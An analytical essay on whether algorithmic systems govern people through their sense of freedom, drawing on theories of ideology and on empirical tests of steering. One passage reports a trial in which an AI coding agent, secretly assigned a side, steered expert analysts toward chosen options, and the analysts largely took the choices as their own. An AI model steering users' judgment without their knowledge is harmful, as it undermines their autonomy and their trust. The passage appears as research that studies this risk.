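# Feeling free while being controlled: the argument that AI systems govern through perceived autonomy

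## What the argument claims and how it could be tested

Software determines the order in which many people see news, videos, songs, products and offers of work. Some critics hold that such systems control people, and that the control works best on people who feel they are choosing freely. Theorists of ideology (the beliefs and practices that lead people to accept an order that works against them because it seems natural or their own choice) made the same argument about schools, churches and newspapers long before news feeds existed. Digital platforms provide new cases and a way to test the argument, because the companies that arrange people's choices record the responses and can vary the arrangement at random.

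Suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner, meaning to watch for ten minutes. The app shows her a ranked feed, but she can scroll past anything, search for something else or put the phone down without penalty. The company wants people to watch for longer, and since its engineers changed the ranking last month, users like her have stayed four minutes longer on an average evening. If a researcher asked, she would sincerely say that she watched what she felt like watching.

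Whether that is control or an improved product depends on what "control" means. The everyday word covers at least three things, and people on both sides of the debate tend to infer one from another.

### Steering, felt autonomy and actual autonomy

Steering means changing what people do, by design and towards the operator's goal, without removing their options or threatening them. The new ranking counts because the engineers made it to raise viewing time, and viewing time rose. It would count even if nobody at the company wished the viewer ill or had her in mind. Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. Defining steering by its design and goal avoids this difficulty, but the definition also covers many harmless things,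 such as a canteen manager moving fruit to eye level to sell more of it. Economists call that a nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices while leaving every option open. Dark patterns, the interface designs that get users to do what they did not intend, are related but less innocent.

Unlike a canteen counter, a feed rearranges itself for each visitor. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser calls such settings adaptive choice architectures. A choice architecture is the context in which someone makes a decision. The software that rearranges the feed is a recommender, which selects or orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. The system logs what people clicked, finished, skipped or came back to. A statistical model fitted to those records estimates how likely a given user is to click on a given video, or how many minutes they will watch. The system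 puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top, then refits the model using people's responses to the new ordering. This is called engagement optimisation when the operator chooses to maximise measured use. The system can do this without any information about why a video holds attention. The records only show what people did with the items the system put in front of them, so they mix what people wanted with what was on offer.

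Felt autonomy is a person's sense of choosing their actions freely. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, often with items from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. *Too much, too little, or just right?*, a study of well-being in work with AI, uses that theory's definition of autonomy, which refers to people's efforts "to experience themselves as the origin of their behavior".

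Actual autonomy is harder to define and measure. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, analyse it as competence (roughly, having the skills to decide well) and authenticity (roughly, deciding from values that are one's own). On their account, a shift in values that someone never notices can erode autonomy. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, an article on conversational recommenders, adds the capacity to reflect and the self-control to act on that reflection. It argues that existing recommenders bypass the skills people use to form preferences through deliberation. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own, since everyone's values are shaped by outside influences, and there is no agreed scale for measuring actual autonomy.

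Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A running app that pesters a user to go out on the days she had planned to run serves the company's interest in daily use, but it also arguably gives her more control over her life. Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of autonomy as self-control. They conclude that a recommender can extend autonomy by filtering information, or can act as a remote control that narrows what the user is able to do. Felt autonomy can also drop when a person is free to refuse. Interviews in *Algorithmically curated music listening and academic stress recovery in university students* suggested that students who highly valued managing their own emotions resisted the recommended songs, even though they recognised that the songs might help and could override the software at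 any moment. A person can also feel free while having little self-control, even without an operator, as may happen to a man who plays patience with a pack of cards until three every morning.

So the viewer's sincere report isn't enough to show whether the ranking influenced her, and even proof that it did would leave open whether it wronged her.

### One argument in three versions

In these terms the critics' argument runs roughly as follows.

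1. Operators of algorithmic systems can steer people.
2. People under this kind of steering usually go on feeling free.
3. People resist an influence when they notice it or feel pushed, and someone who feels free does neither.
4. So operators steer people more effectively when they leave the feeling of freedom intact.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which treats being unaware of an influence and feeling free as the same condition, though either can occur without the other. A customer who reads a sign explaining that the canteen moved the fruit to sell more of it has noticed the influence, but most likely still feels free to take the cake. Someone else may feel constrained by an app without knowing why.

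A person who accepts only the first two steps holds the coexistence claim, which is that operators can steer people who still feel free. The stronger concealment claim is that steering works because people do not notice it, so it should weaken when they do. The dependence claim is that the feeling of freedom itself makes steering more effective. This is close to the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's view of digital power, and it is the only version that supports the conclusion in step 4. If steering depended only on concealment, operators would need to keep people unaware of it, but how free those people felt would not matter.

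The dependence claim usually rests on reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom feels threatened. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* treats perceived autonomy as a boundary condition on how consumers respond to AI advice, meaning a factor that changes the strength of another effect. The dependence claim has the same form. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing human-like AI systems, describes a mechanism that would fit both concealment and dependence. The system presses its recommendation with warmth or apparent expertise, and the user does not resist because they feel no coercion. This is plausible, but feeling free could also make a person more willing to refuse.

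Tony Bader's "autonomy paradox" is a recent statement of the argument, and it shows how easily the versions can be confused. Bader, the chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, set it out in the journal *AI and Ethics* and summarised it in *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*. He argues that people feel more autonomous than ever because platforms keep offering them personalised choices, but that the same personalisation steers them. This creates a gap, in his view, between the autonomy people experience and their control over how their preferences form.

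That is the coexistence claim. Bader leans towards concealment in adding that people credit their decisions entirely to themselves because the influence is invisible. But this explains why people misjudge the source of their choices, not why the steering succeeds. Bader also suspects that protecting autonomy will take more than transparency or disclosure, which would be odd if the steering worked because it was invisible. Nothing in the summary bears on dependence. Bader doesn't present the argument as an empirical finding, since the idea came from reading and everyday observation rather than any single experiment or dataset. One of the observations was that people's behaviour had become remarkably predictable. This is weaker evidence of steering than it looks, because behaviour can be predicted without being influenced, as when a barista predicts a regular's order.

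Bader's later article, the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), moves the idea into offices. A recruiter approves a shortlist, or a credit officer signs off a loan, after software has ranked the options and set the default. Here a further explanation comes in. The deadline is close and challenging the system takes extra work, so people defer. An employee in that position may see exactly what the software is doing, feel rather cornered by it, and go along anyway, in which case neither concealment nor dependence is needed to account for the result. (Anderson and Pro use the same phrase in *The autonomy paradox*, a paper on political behaviour, for something else: AI systems can make it easier to take part in politics while weakening the independence of people's political judgment, or the reverse.)

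### The dependence claim as an interaction

The dependence claim is about how two causes combine, and a little notation keeps it from sliding into something weaker. Let Y(s, f) be the share of people who do what the operator wants. Set s to 1 if the operator steers them and 0 if not, and set f to 1 if they feel free and 0 if they do not. The claim is then

[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] > [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

The left side is the effect of steering on people who feel free, and the right side is the effect on people who don't. Statisticians call the difference between these effects an interaction. The figures below are invented for illustration.

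| | Without steering | With steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who feel free | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| People who do not feel free | 20% | 28% | 8 points |

The interaction is 20 minus 8, or 12 percentage points. If it were zero, steering would work equally well on both groups, and the dependence claim would be false no matter how free everyone felt.

The unsteered column is easy to leave out, but the results can mislead without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that steering raises compliance from 30% to 50% among people who feel free and from 20% to 40% among the rest. Steering adds 20 points in both groups, and the people who feel free are more likely to comply even without it. Anyone who looked only at steered users would see 50% against 40% and might wrongly conclude that feeling free had made the steering stronger.

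The result can also depend on whether effects are compared as differences or as ratios. If steering raises compliance from 20% to 40% in one group and from 10% to 20% in the other, the effect is 10 points larger in the first group, but compliance has doubled in both. Researchers need to say beforehand which comparison they will use.

Interactions also require large samples to detect. Given the figures in the table, an experiment would need about 80 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point effect of steering among people who feel free, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 12-point interaction with the same reliability would take around 415 people in each of four groups, or ten times as many people in all. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

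### What random assignment adds to a survey

A survey might find that the users who feel freest on a platform also follow its recommendations most. Feeling free may have made them easier to steer. Or the recommender may suit their tastes, which would explain both. They may also have followed the recommendations first and later told themselves they had chosen freely. More survey questions would not help much, because respondents do not know what they would have watched under a different ranking.

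A randomised experiment provides the missing comparison by assigning viewers to different rankings by chance. The groups then differ in other ways only by luck, so with enough people, any sizeable gap in their behaviour is the effect of the ranking. The result is an average, so it does not identify which viewers the ranking influenced.

A trial at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), gives an idea of how far the two methods can diverge. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again at the recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned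 a side.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent steered them towards 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip had decided which option that was. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent steered them towards it than when it steered them away. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Afterwards, more than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

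Interviews alone would have suggested that the analysts were using their own professional judgment. The trial supports the coexistence claim if a sense of ownership is accepted as a rough measure of felt autonomy. It does not test the dependence claim, because nobody varied how free the analysts felt. None of them knew about the lean, so the trial also does not show whether knowing would have weakened its effect.

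### What would count against each version

The coexistence claim predicts that people report feeling free while an operator is demonstrably steering them. The evidence would count against it if, whenever a randomised experiment showed that a design had changed behaviour, the people exposed to the design also reported feeling markedly less free than the comparison group. This test is easy to meet, and meeting it would show that people's feeling of freedom is a poor indicator of whether they are being influenced, but not that the feeling helps the operator steer them.

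The concealment claim implies that disclosure weakens steering. If people who know about the influence shift just as far as people who do not, that would count against the claim. The experimenter has to check that participants understood and remembered the notice disclosing the influence. Otherwise, if the notice changes nothing, a defender of the claim could reply that nobody read it.

Disclosure can also change how free people feel, so a finding that a notice weakens steering would be ambiguous too. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, gave 557 business students AI recommendations on organisational decisions, some with a detailed rationale and some with hardly any. Students who got the detailed version reported less autonomy, an average of 3.73 against 3.84, though the pattern reversed among those who scored high on openness to experience. The difference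 is small (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and explaining a recommendation is not the same as revealing an operator's goal. Still, a notice could weaken steering either by making people aware of the steering or by making them feel less free. The first would favour concealment and the second dependence, and an experiment cannot separate them without measuring felt autonomy.

If the dependence claim is true, making people feel freer should strengthen the effect of steering. A well-powered experiment that raised felt freedom and found no change in the effect of steering would count against the claim, and one that found a weaker effect would count against it more heavily. Felt freedom is hard to manipulate on its own. An experimenter who gives one group a working off switch changes their options as well as their feelings, and either could cause a difference in compliance. A clean test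 has to make people feel freer, confirm with a questionnaire that they do, and leave their actual options unchanged.

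## The theory of ideology: why people may accept power as their own choice

The dependence claim is centuries older than any experiment that could test it. It grew out of the question of why most subjects obey most of the time without a soldier standing over them, even though they far outnumber their rulers. Between the 1540s and the 1980s, five writers offered explanations that critics of digital platforms still draw on. These explanations do not fit together well, and some do not support the dependence claim.

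### Why the many obey the few

Étienne de La Boétie wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1548, when he was a law student of about eighteen. Harry Kurz translated it into English in 1942. La Boétie observes that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects supply the rest by spying, fighting and paying for him. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without being attacked, like a statue that has lost its pedestal. La Boétie therefore asks why they continue to serve.

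His first answer is custom. A conquered people submits because it has to, but its children obey without regret because they have never known freedom. No one has to trick them into obeying. He illustrates the effect of upbringing with a story about Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, who raised two dogs from one litter, one in the kitchen and the other in the fields. When Lycurgus put a bowl of soup and a hare in front of them, the kitchen dog ran to the soup and the field dog to the hare.

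La Boétie thinks rulers use tricks as well. He writes that after the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there, proclaimed that the inhabitants were to enjoy them, and never needed to use force against them again. La Boétie adds that most tyrants pursue in secret what Cyrus did openly. If the story is true, it is some evidence against the claim that this kind of control depends on concealment, since the distraction worked even though Cyrus made little effort to hide it.

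La Boétie applies the phrase "the mainspring and the secret of domination" to profit. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, until almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free. This arrangement would work just as well if everyone in it felt trapped. The tyrant's supporters know whom they serve, and they hardly feel free. A courtier must do more than follow orders, as a peasant does; he must also guess the ruler's wishes, study his face and take up his pleasures.

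### Governing what people want

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Émile* (1762), a treatise on education built around an imaginary pupil, contains a clear early statement of the dependence claim, with a tutor in place of the tyrant. Rousseau argues that when a master gives orders, the child uses his intelligence to get around them and bargains for a week of indulgence in return for an hour's work. The tutor should therefore give no orders, and should arrange the boy's surroundings so that the boy wants to do what the tutor has already planned.

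Rousseau's Émile learns to read without being told to. He receives notes inviting him to a dinner or a boating trip, but sometimes nobody is there to read them to him until he has missed the treat. When the next note comes, he struggles through half of it himself, learns that he is to go somewhere tomorrow to drink cream, and tries hard to make out where. Rousseau's general rule is that the pupil should believe he is master while the tutor really is. "There is no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom," he writes.

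Rousseau gives two reasons. The first is that a child who meets no opposition has nothing to resist, which is roughly what psychologists now call the absence of reactance. The second, which gets less attention than it deserves, is that the child has nothing to hide. He shows himself as he is, so the tutor can study him at leisure and adapt the next lesson accordingly. On this account, the feeling of freedom lowers the pupil's guard and gives the controller better information.

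In Rousseau's example, though, Émile does not know about the tutor's arrangements, so he may feel free only because the control is hidden. He is also a fictional character. Rousseau meant the method to produce an unusually self-reliant adult, unlike a peasant who has done as he was told all his life. If Rousseau was right that it would, the tutor's steering increases the pupil's actual autonomy.

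Rousseau's tutor guides his pupil by arranging situations. Herbert Marcuse (1964) argued in *One-Dimensional Man* that a whole economy could do something similar to adults by producing the needs that it then satisfies. He calls a need false if particular social interests have imposed it on people to hold them down, and he says that such needs perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He counts most wishes to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest among these false needs. In his view, only the needs for food, clothing and housing, at the level a culture can provide, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

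Suppose a worker wants a car and a hi-fi set, and takes on more hours to pay for them. She enjoys them. Because her life is comfortable, and visibly better than her parents' was, she sees no reason to ask whether a society this productive still needs her to work so much. By spending her wages on these goods, she supports the industries that advertise next year's model.

Marcuse treats her enjoyment as real. People recognise themselves in their cars and kitchens, he writes, and the identification "is not illusion but reality". He therefore gives little weight to the number of options. Someone can choose freely among many brands even if every option helps sustain the existing arrangement, and liberty then becomes "a powerful instrument of domination". He also doubts that people still have much of an inner self that could object. Older accounts described people absorbing outside demands into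 a private mind that could resist them, but he thinks mass production and mass media have eroded that private space.

In Marcuse's theory, people accept power mainly because it satisfies them. The worker stays because she gets what she wants, and her sense of having chosen it may be only a by-product. This supports the claim that feeling free can coexist with being controlled, but Marcuse does not separately address whether she would be harder to govern if she felt less free.

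### Being addressed as a free person

Louis Althusser (1970), a French Marxist philosopher, gave the feeling of freedom a much larger role. He located ideology in what people regularly do, such as attending mass, sitting through a school day or playing a match at a sports club, more than in their ideas. He borrowed from Pascal the idea that a person who kneels and moves his lips in prayer will come to believe. He also rejected the view that priests and despots invent useful lies for everyone else to believe.

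Althusser calls the central process interpellation, or hailing. Someone in the street, perhaps a policeman, calls out "Hey, you there!" One person turns round, accepting that the call was meant for him, and Althusser says that this turn makes him a subject. The scene only illustrates the idea, because in his account nobody is first an unaddressed individual and later a subject. A family, for example, has a surname and a place ready for a child before it is born.

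The argument relies on two senses of the word "subject". A subject is the author of her own actions, and also someone under a higher authority, as in a king's subjects. People who believe they act freely recognise the place society gives them as their own ("It really is me, I am here, a worker, a boss or a soldier!") and carry out its duties "all by themselves". The police deal with the few who don't. In this theory, control works through people's conviction that they are acting freely, rather than merely being hidden by it.

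This sounds like the purest form of the dependence claim, but it is very hard to test, because Althusser holds that everyone has always already been a subject. If he is right, there is nobody in whom to observe Y(1, 0), the behaviour of people who are steered and do not feel free. A researcher could compare stronger and weaker forms of address, such as a message that treats the reader as a responsible chooser and one that doesn't, but this would test a milder theory than his. Althusser himself called one of his main theses, that ideology has a material existence, "unproven". The sociologist Michael Burawoy later gave the theory a more concrete setting with a study of factory work, which Alexandros Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, calls a workplace variation on Althusser.

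People often quote Michel Foucault, a former student of Althusser's, in support of the same conclusion. In *The Subject and Power* (1982), he wrote, "Power is exercised only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free." For Foucault, violence acts on a body and closes off possibilities, while power acts on what people do, by making some actions easier and others harder. Power exists only where the other person could respond in more than one way, so a slave in chains is under physical constraint and not in a relation of power. Foucault uses "govern" broadly to mean structuring the field of actions open to others. This is close to what steering means here, except that at the extreme it also includes threats and outright prohibition.

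It is not the dependence claim, however. The freedom that Foucault has in mind consists in having several courses of action, and a person can have them without feeling free. A prisoner on day release may feel utterly trapped, although he could miss his train back. The link between freedom and power is also a matter of definition. If the options disappear, he no longer calls the relationship power, but this leaves open whether people obey more readily when they feel free. He even sets aside the old puzzle, remarking that voluntary servitude is not the crucial problem, since "how could we seek to be slaves?" What interests him is the continuing contest between those who direct and those who resist. (Byung-Chul Han later departed from Foucault by arguing that power in the information age works on the psyche, a view that Anyue Zhang summarises in the *McGill Journal of Political Science*.)

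### What "really controlled" means

Suppose each of these writers considered the woman with the video app and its new ranking.

Marcuse would ask where a viewer's wish to unwind with videos came from. If it is a false need, she is controlled even on evenings when the ranking of videos makes no difference to her, because the control works through the wish itself. His theory also implies that she would have other needs under freer conditions and that she could recover them. Foucault would say that the ranking exercises power over her precisely because she could do something else, but he would not add that she has a truer self underneath. He prefers not to speak of "an essential freedom" and calls a society without power relations an abstraction, though he also insists that no particular relation of power is necessary and that people can undermine any of them.

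Althusser would try to explain why she is confident that she is the one choosing. La Boétie would ask who profits from her viewing and how she got used to it. Rousseau would look for a difference between who appears to be in control and who is, and might approve of it if the videos were doing her good.

These differences affect what a piece of evidence can prove. A randomised trial of two rankings can show that one of them kept people watching, which settles whether the operator exercised power in Foucault's sense. It provides almost no evidence on Marcuse's question of whether users' wants are their own, because the people in both groups arrived with the same tastes and the same tiring jobs. A critic who proves influence in Foucault's sense therefore can't conclude from it that users' wants are not their own. Likewise, a company that shows its new ranking had no effect on viewing time has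 not answered the complaint that it helped to form the habit of viewing years ago.

### The missing mechanism

In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), a title taken from La Boétie, Michael Rosen attacks most later theories of ideology. He argues that theorists notice that a belief helps sustain a social order, then assume that this explains why people hold it. Workers' patriotism may benefit factory owners, for example, but that benefit does not explain why the workers are patriotic. The philosopher Jon Elster had earlier made the same objection to Marxist social science in general.

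Elster accepted explanations of this type only under five conditions. A pattern of behaviour X exists because of its benefit B to some group only if X produces B, B is good for the group, the people producing X did not intend B, the group does not recognise that B comes from X, and B feeds back through the group to keep X in place. (If someone intends the benefit, their plan explains the behaviour and this test isn't needed.) Biology usually meets the feedback condition, because animals with useful traits leave more offspring. Theories of ideology rarely meet it, because natural selection doesn't preserve beliefs for benefiting employers.

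The objection is weak against the earliest texts, because tyrants and tutors intend what they bring about and custom is a familiar mechanism. It is strongest against Althusser, who gave up the simple explanation that somebody planned the outcome. The influence of schools and churches can explain how beliefs spread, but not why the beliefs that spread are the ones that suit the ruling class. In a postscript, Althusser sketches the beginning of a mechanism, saying that a class has to win control of these institutions through a bitter and continuous struggle.

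The best general reply came from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who pointed out that we can have good reason to think something exists because of its effects long before we know how those effects explain it. Naturalists before Darwin, for example, could reasonably believe that animals have useful features because the features are useful. Cohen's point seems right, but few theorists of ideology have tried to gather the considerable evidence it requires. They would have to show that, across many societies, popular beliefs change when the interests of the powerful change, and that they do so more reliably than other explanations predict.

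In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster argues that people limit their wants to what they can get because wanting the unobtainable is painful, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Rulers benefit from this, but that benefit doesn't cause it. The same thing can happen without a ruler, as when a runner with a ruined knee stops wanting to run. One way to test for it is to make the option available and see whether the person still doesn't want it.

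Digital platforms are in one respect easier to explain than the societies these writers had in mind. When a company tests two rankings and keeps the one that increases viewing time, the benefit to the company explains why that ranking persists. Such testing routinely provides the feedback that Elster found missing. But it selects designs for viewing time and tells us little about users' beliefs. It would favour designs that leave people feeling free only if feeling free makes them watch for longer, which needs separate evidence.

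### When denial counts as proof

Althusser writes that people in ideology believe themselves to be outside it, and that "ideology never says, 'I am ideological'". A woman who denies that an app controls her is therefore doing what the theory predicts. If she agreed that it did, most critics would take that as confirmation too. Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Marxism and psychoanalysis, whose followers seemed to him able to fit any observation into their theories.

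Let H be the hypothesis that she is controlled and D her denial. The denial supports H only if P(D | H) is greater than P(D | not H), that is, if controlled people deny being controlled more often than uncontrolled people do. If 90% of each group would deny it, her denial does not change the odds of H. If controlled people do deny it more often, they must admit it less often, so an admission would count against H, and a critic cannot treat both answers as support.

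A defender can sensibly treat such statements as uninformative and rest the case on other evidence. Parts of the tradition allow this. If custom explains obedience, as La Boétie thinks, people who remember an earlier freedom should resist more than their children do, and historians could check whether they did. Marcuse also made claims that events could contradict. In 1964 he described a society that was suffocating the needs that demand liberation, in which refusing to go along seemed "neurotic and impotent". Large student and anti-war movements followed within a few years, and many of the people in them had read him. A defender could reply that consumer society eventually absorbed those movements, and perhaps it did. But a defender who would have counted both quiet and revolt as confirmation had not made a prediction that either could test.

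### Who decides what people need

Calling someone's need false means telling her that she is wrong about what is good for her. Marcuse saw this difficulty and held that no tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are false. He argued that individuals must decide for themselves, but only "in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. As long as they are indoctrinated, he thought, their answer is not really theirs.

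This doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide when people are free enough for their answers to count. If the critic decides, the critic has taken on the tribunal's role. If people decide for themselves, many will say they are already free enough, and their answer that they like their cars would then have to count.

A better reply leaves the verdict to the person concerned and asks the critic only for information. Raymond Geuss developed a version of this reply in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), and Bernard Williams later defended a similar test, which asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. In the viewer's case, the critic explains that engineers tuned the ranking to raise viewing time, and the viewer decides whether she still endorses how she spends her evenings. She may be annoyed and delete the app,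 or she may not mind. If she doesn't mind, a critic who accepts the test has to accept her answer, unless there is some independent reason to think she has misunderstood. The test is not perfect, because every preference has a history. Learning that he loves opera because his mother played it on Sundays gives a man no reason to stop listening.

Foucault largely escapes the charge of condescension because he doesn't claim to know anyone's true needs. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1981 that this leaves him without a standard for telling acceptable power from unacceptable power, so he cannot explain why anyone should resist power. Foucault does call the questioning of power relations "a permanent political task", but this gives no guidance about which of them to change first, or whether to change how videos are ranked.

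### People who comply with their eyes open

All of this assumes that obedient people have in some way come to accept their situation, but they may obey only because the alternatives are worse. La Boétie partly recognised this. He says that people show the tyrant's favourites outward respect while "fuming in their hearts", and that lovers of liberty under the Grand Turk achieve nothing because they cannot identify one another. Yet he also tells his readers, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", which is true only if a whole people does so together.

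The arithmetic is discouraging. Say a person gains b from taking part in a revolt that succeeds and loses c from taking part in one that fails, and she puts the chance that enough others will join at p. Joining is worth it only if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, she needs to be more than 90% sure that the others will join. The gain is also likely to be small, because she would enjoy most of the benefits of a successful revolt even if she stayed at home. A million people could therefore obey a ruler whom they all detest and see through. Rosen offers such coordination problems as a rival explanation for much of what ideology was supposed to explain.

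Fieldwork gives the point some support. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s and found that poor villagers were deferential in front of their richer neighbours and often scathing about them elsewhere. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished a "thick" theory, that subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, from a "thin" one, that they only think the position is inevitable. Scott rejected both, arguing that people who defer in public are usually critical in private. Minotakis argues that in workplaces, the weakening of unions and the spread of insecure jobs since the 1970s have brought coercion back through the threat of unemployment. An employee who obeys because of that threat is controlled, but threats fall outside steering as defined here, and her obedience doesn't support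 any theory about feeling free.

Defenders of the theory of ideology can reasonably reply that "there is no better option" is itself a belief, which may be mistaken and which someone may have spread deliberately. Fear also explains obedience better than it explains affection. La Boétie, following Tacitus, reports that the Roman people remembered Nero's games and mourned him after his death, when he could no longer punish them.

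That suggests a rough way to tell the two explanations apart. If people comply only because they would lose too much by leaving, they should leave once they know they would lose little. Those who stay are harder to interpret, because they may have learned to want the arrangement or may simply like it.

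## From ideology to algorithms: Han, Rouvroy, Yeung and Chun

Older theories of ideology placed power mostly in enclosed institutions such as schools, factories and churches. In his "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that these enclosures were giving way to a continuous adjustment of people who move about freely. He illustrated this with a city imagined by Félix Guattari, where an electronic card opens every barrier but may stop working on a given day. Later writers, who had search engines and news feeds to study, disagree about what the software does to people and whether it matters how free those people feel.

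### Inviting people to disclose themselves

Byung-Chul Han holds the dependence claim in its plainest form. His book *Psychopolitics* (2014, in English 2017) contrasts the power of a factory owner or prison warder, who forbids and punishes, with a friendlier power that encourages people to post, share and improve themselves. In a passage that The Living Library reproduces, Han writes that this newer power works "through pleasing and fulfilling" and aims to make people dependent more than obedient.

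Influencers, who earn money by posting about their lives, are one of Han's main examples. *Between Critique and Determinism* (Sánchez Lorda, 2026), a review of Han's later book *Infocracy*, applies the theory to the "ThatGirl" videos that began on TikTok, in which women get up early to exercise, eat a nutritious breakfast, follow an expensive skincare routine and write in a notebook. A woman chooses to make such a video without being ordered to, and in doing so gives the platform a record of her habits. Because the platform ranks frequent posters higher, she posts more. If her audience shrinks, she may blame her own lack of discipline and set the alarm earlier. She then supervises herself, at no cost to the platform. In a passage from *Psychopolitics* quoted by the reviewer Brian Haman, Han writes that people absorb such power relations, which are "then interpreted as freedom".

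Han compares this with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where an inspector in a central tower could see into every cell without being seen. Prisoners would behave because they could never be sure he wasn't watching. Braguti (2018) explains in *Psicopolitica. Caratteristiche e strategia* that Han's digital version has no tower and causes little fear, so its inmates willingly reveal themselves. Rousseau's tutor could likewise observe his pupil easily because the pupil had nothing to hide.

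In *Infocracy*, Han writes that "it is the feeling of freedom that secures the rule of the regime". *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?*, a sympathetic 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, quotes his explanation that the feeling "stops resistance from forming". But Han also says that people never notice their submission. If that is what prevents resistance, concealment is enough to explain why people don't resist, and the feeling of freedom may be only a sign that the concealment has worked.

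### Acting on people's surroundings

In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, the Belgian philosophers Rouvroy and Berns (2013) describe a power that depends much less on anyone's state of mind. They call it "algorithmic governmentality", adapting a term of Foucault's. In their account, organisations first collect traces of purchases, journeys and searches by default, often before knowing how they will use the data. Software then looks for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. Finally, the organisation matches a person to a profile and changes something around her, such as a price or the order of search results, to make her more likely to do some things and less likely to do others.

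No one asks her what she wants or why at any stage. The software works on fragments of a person's behaviour, such as a single click, and on patterns across many people, such as what those who click that way tend to do next. Rouvroy and Berns say that this replaces consent with "adhesion by default". Ignoring a recommendation also does little damage to the system, because it becomes another data point for refining her profile.

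Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa three days ahead and finds a fare of 180 euros. She checks other sites, finds nothing cheaper and comes back half an hour later to a fare of 230 euros. They say the site has classed her as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket, and the seller is counting on the sudden rise to make her buy before the fare goes up again. If she used another computer, she would still pay 180 euros.

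They leave the airline unnamed, and the suspicion, which many travellers share, may be wrong. Thomas Vissers and colleagues (2014) spent three weeks looking for this kind of price discrimination and found no systematic evidence of it, although some fares changed so often that it was hard to tell why. Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, explicitly sets aside the question of whether such predictions work. She is concerned with what institutions stop doing when they rely on them, such as hearing people's reasons and letting them contest a judgment. That is a fair concern about a lender who turns someone down because of a bad prediction, but the lender hasn't steered the applicant. The claim that profiling changes what people do needs evidence of that change.

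The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, is more specific about how the surroundings change. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps suggests a route to one driver and, if she ignores it, works out another from her new position and the current traffic. Yeung calls such a system a hypernudge, meaning a nudge that software keeps updating from personal data. The system adjusts to what each user does and to trends among all users, and it sends data to the operator, who can reuse them for other purposes. One change to the system can reach millions of people at once.

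In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) argues that the word "hyper" should be reserved for a whole system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, and that personalisation alone is not enough. For example, American school districts have used a short computer script to text students about their financial aid applications, with different messages for those who had not started, were halfway through or had finished.

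Yeung describes hypernudges as extraordinarily powerful, but their speed and scale do not establish that. Google Maps finds a new route when a driver ignores its directions, but this does not show that it makes drivers more likely to follow them. The driver also chose the destination, so her goal and the operator's largely coincide in this example. They coincide less in Yeung's other main example, Facebook's news feed, because Facebook earns more from advertising the longer people stay.

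Yeung leans towards the concealment claim. She expects a cafeteria's nudge towards healthier food to work less well if a notice at the entrance explains it, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark". She doubts that privacy notices could make hypernudges legitimate, partly because hardly anyone reads them. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets online would take 244 hours a year.

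### Freedom and control in the same network

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a media theorist who also studied engineering, looks for control at a lower level, in how computers exchange messages. *Control and Freedom* (2006) discusses the 1990s, when advertisers promised that the internet would set users free and others feared it would put them under constant surveillance. Chun argues that both the hope and the fear equate being free with being in control. The network cannot offer that kind of freedom, because connecting to it also exposes the user's computer to others.

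On many office networks of the time, for example, a computer's network card received every message sent over a shared cable and normally discarded those meant for other machines. A colleague with a simple program could keep them all. A browser also sends and receives data that its user never sees. She feels that she is going wherever she likes, but she leaves a trail, because the address that lets a page reach her also lets others record that she asked for it. On this account, freedom and control can coexist without anyone seducing the user or studying her psychology.

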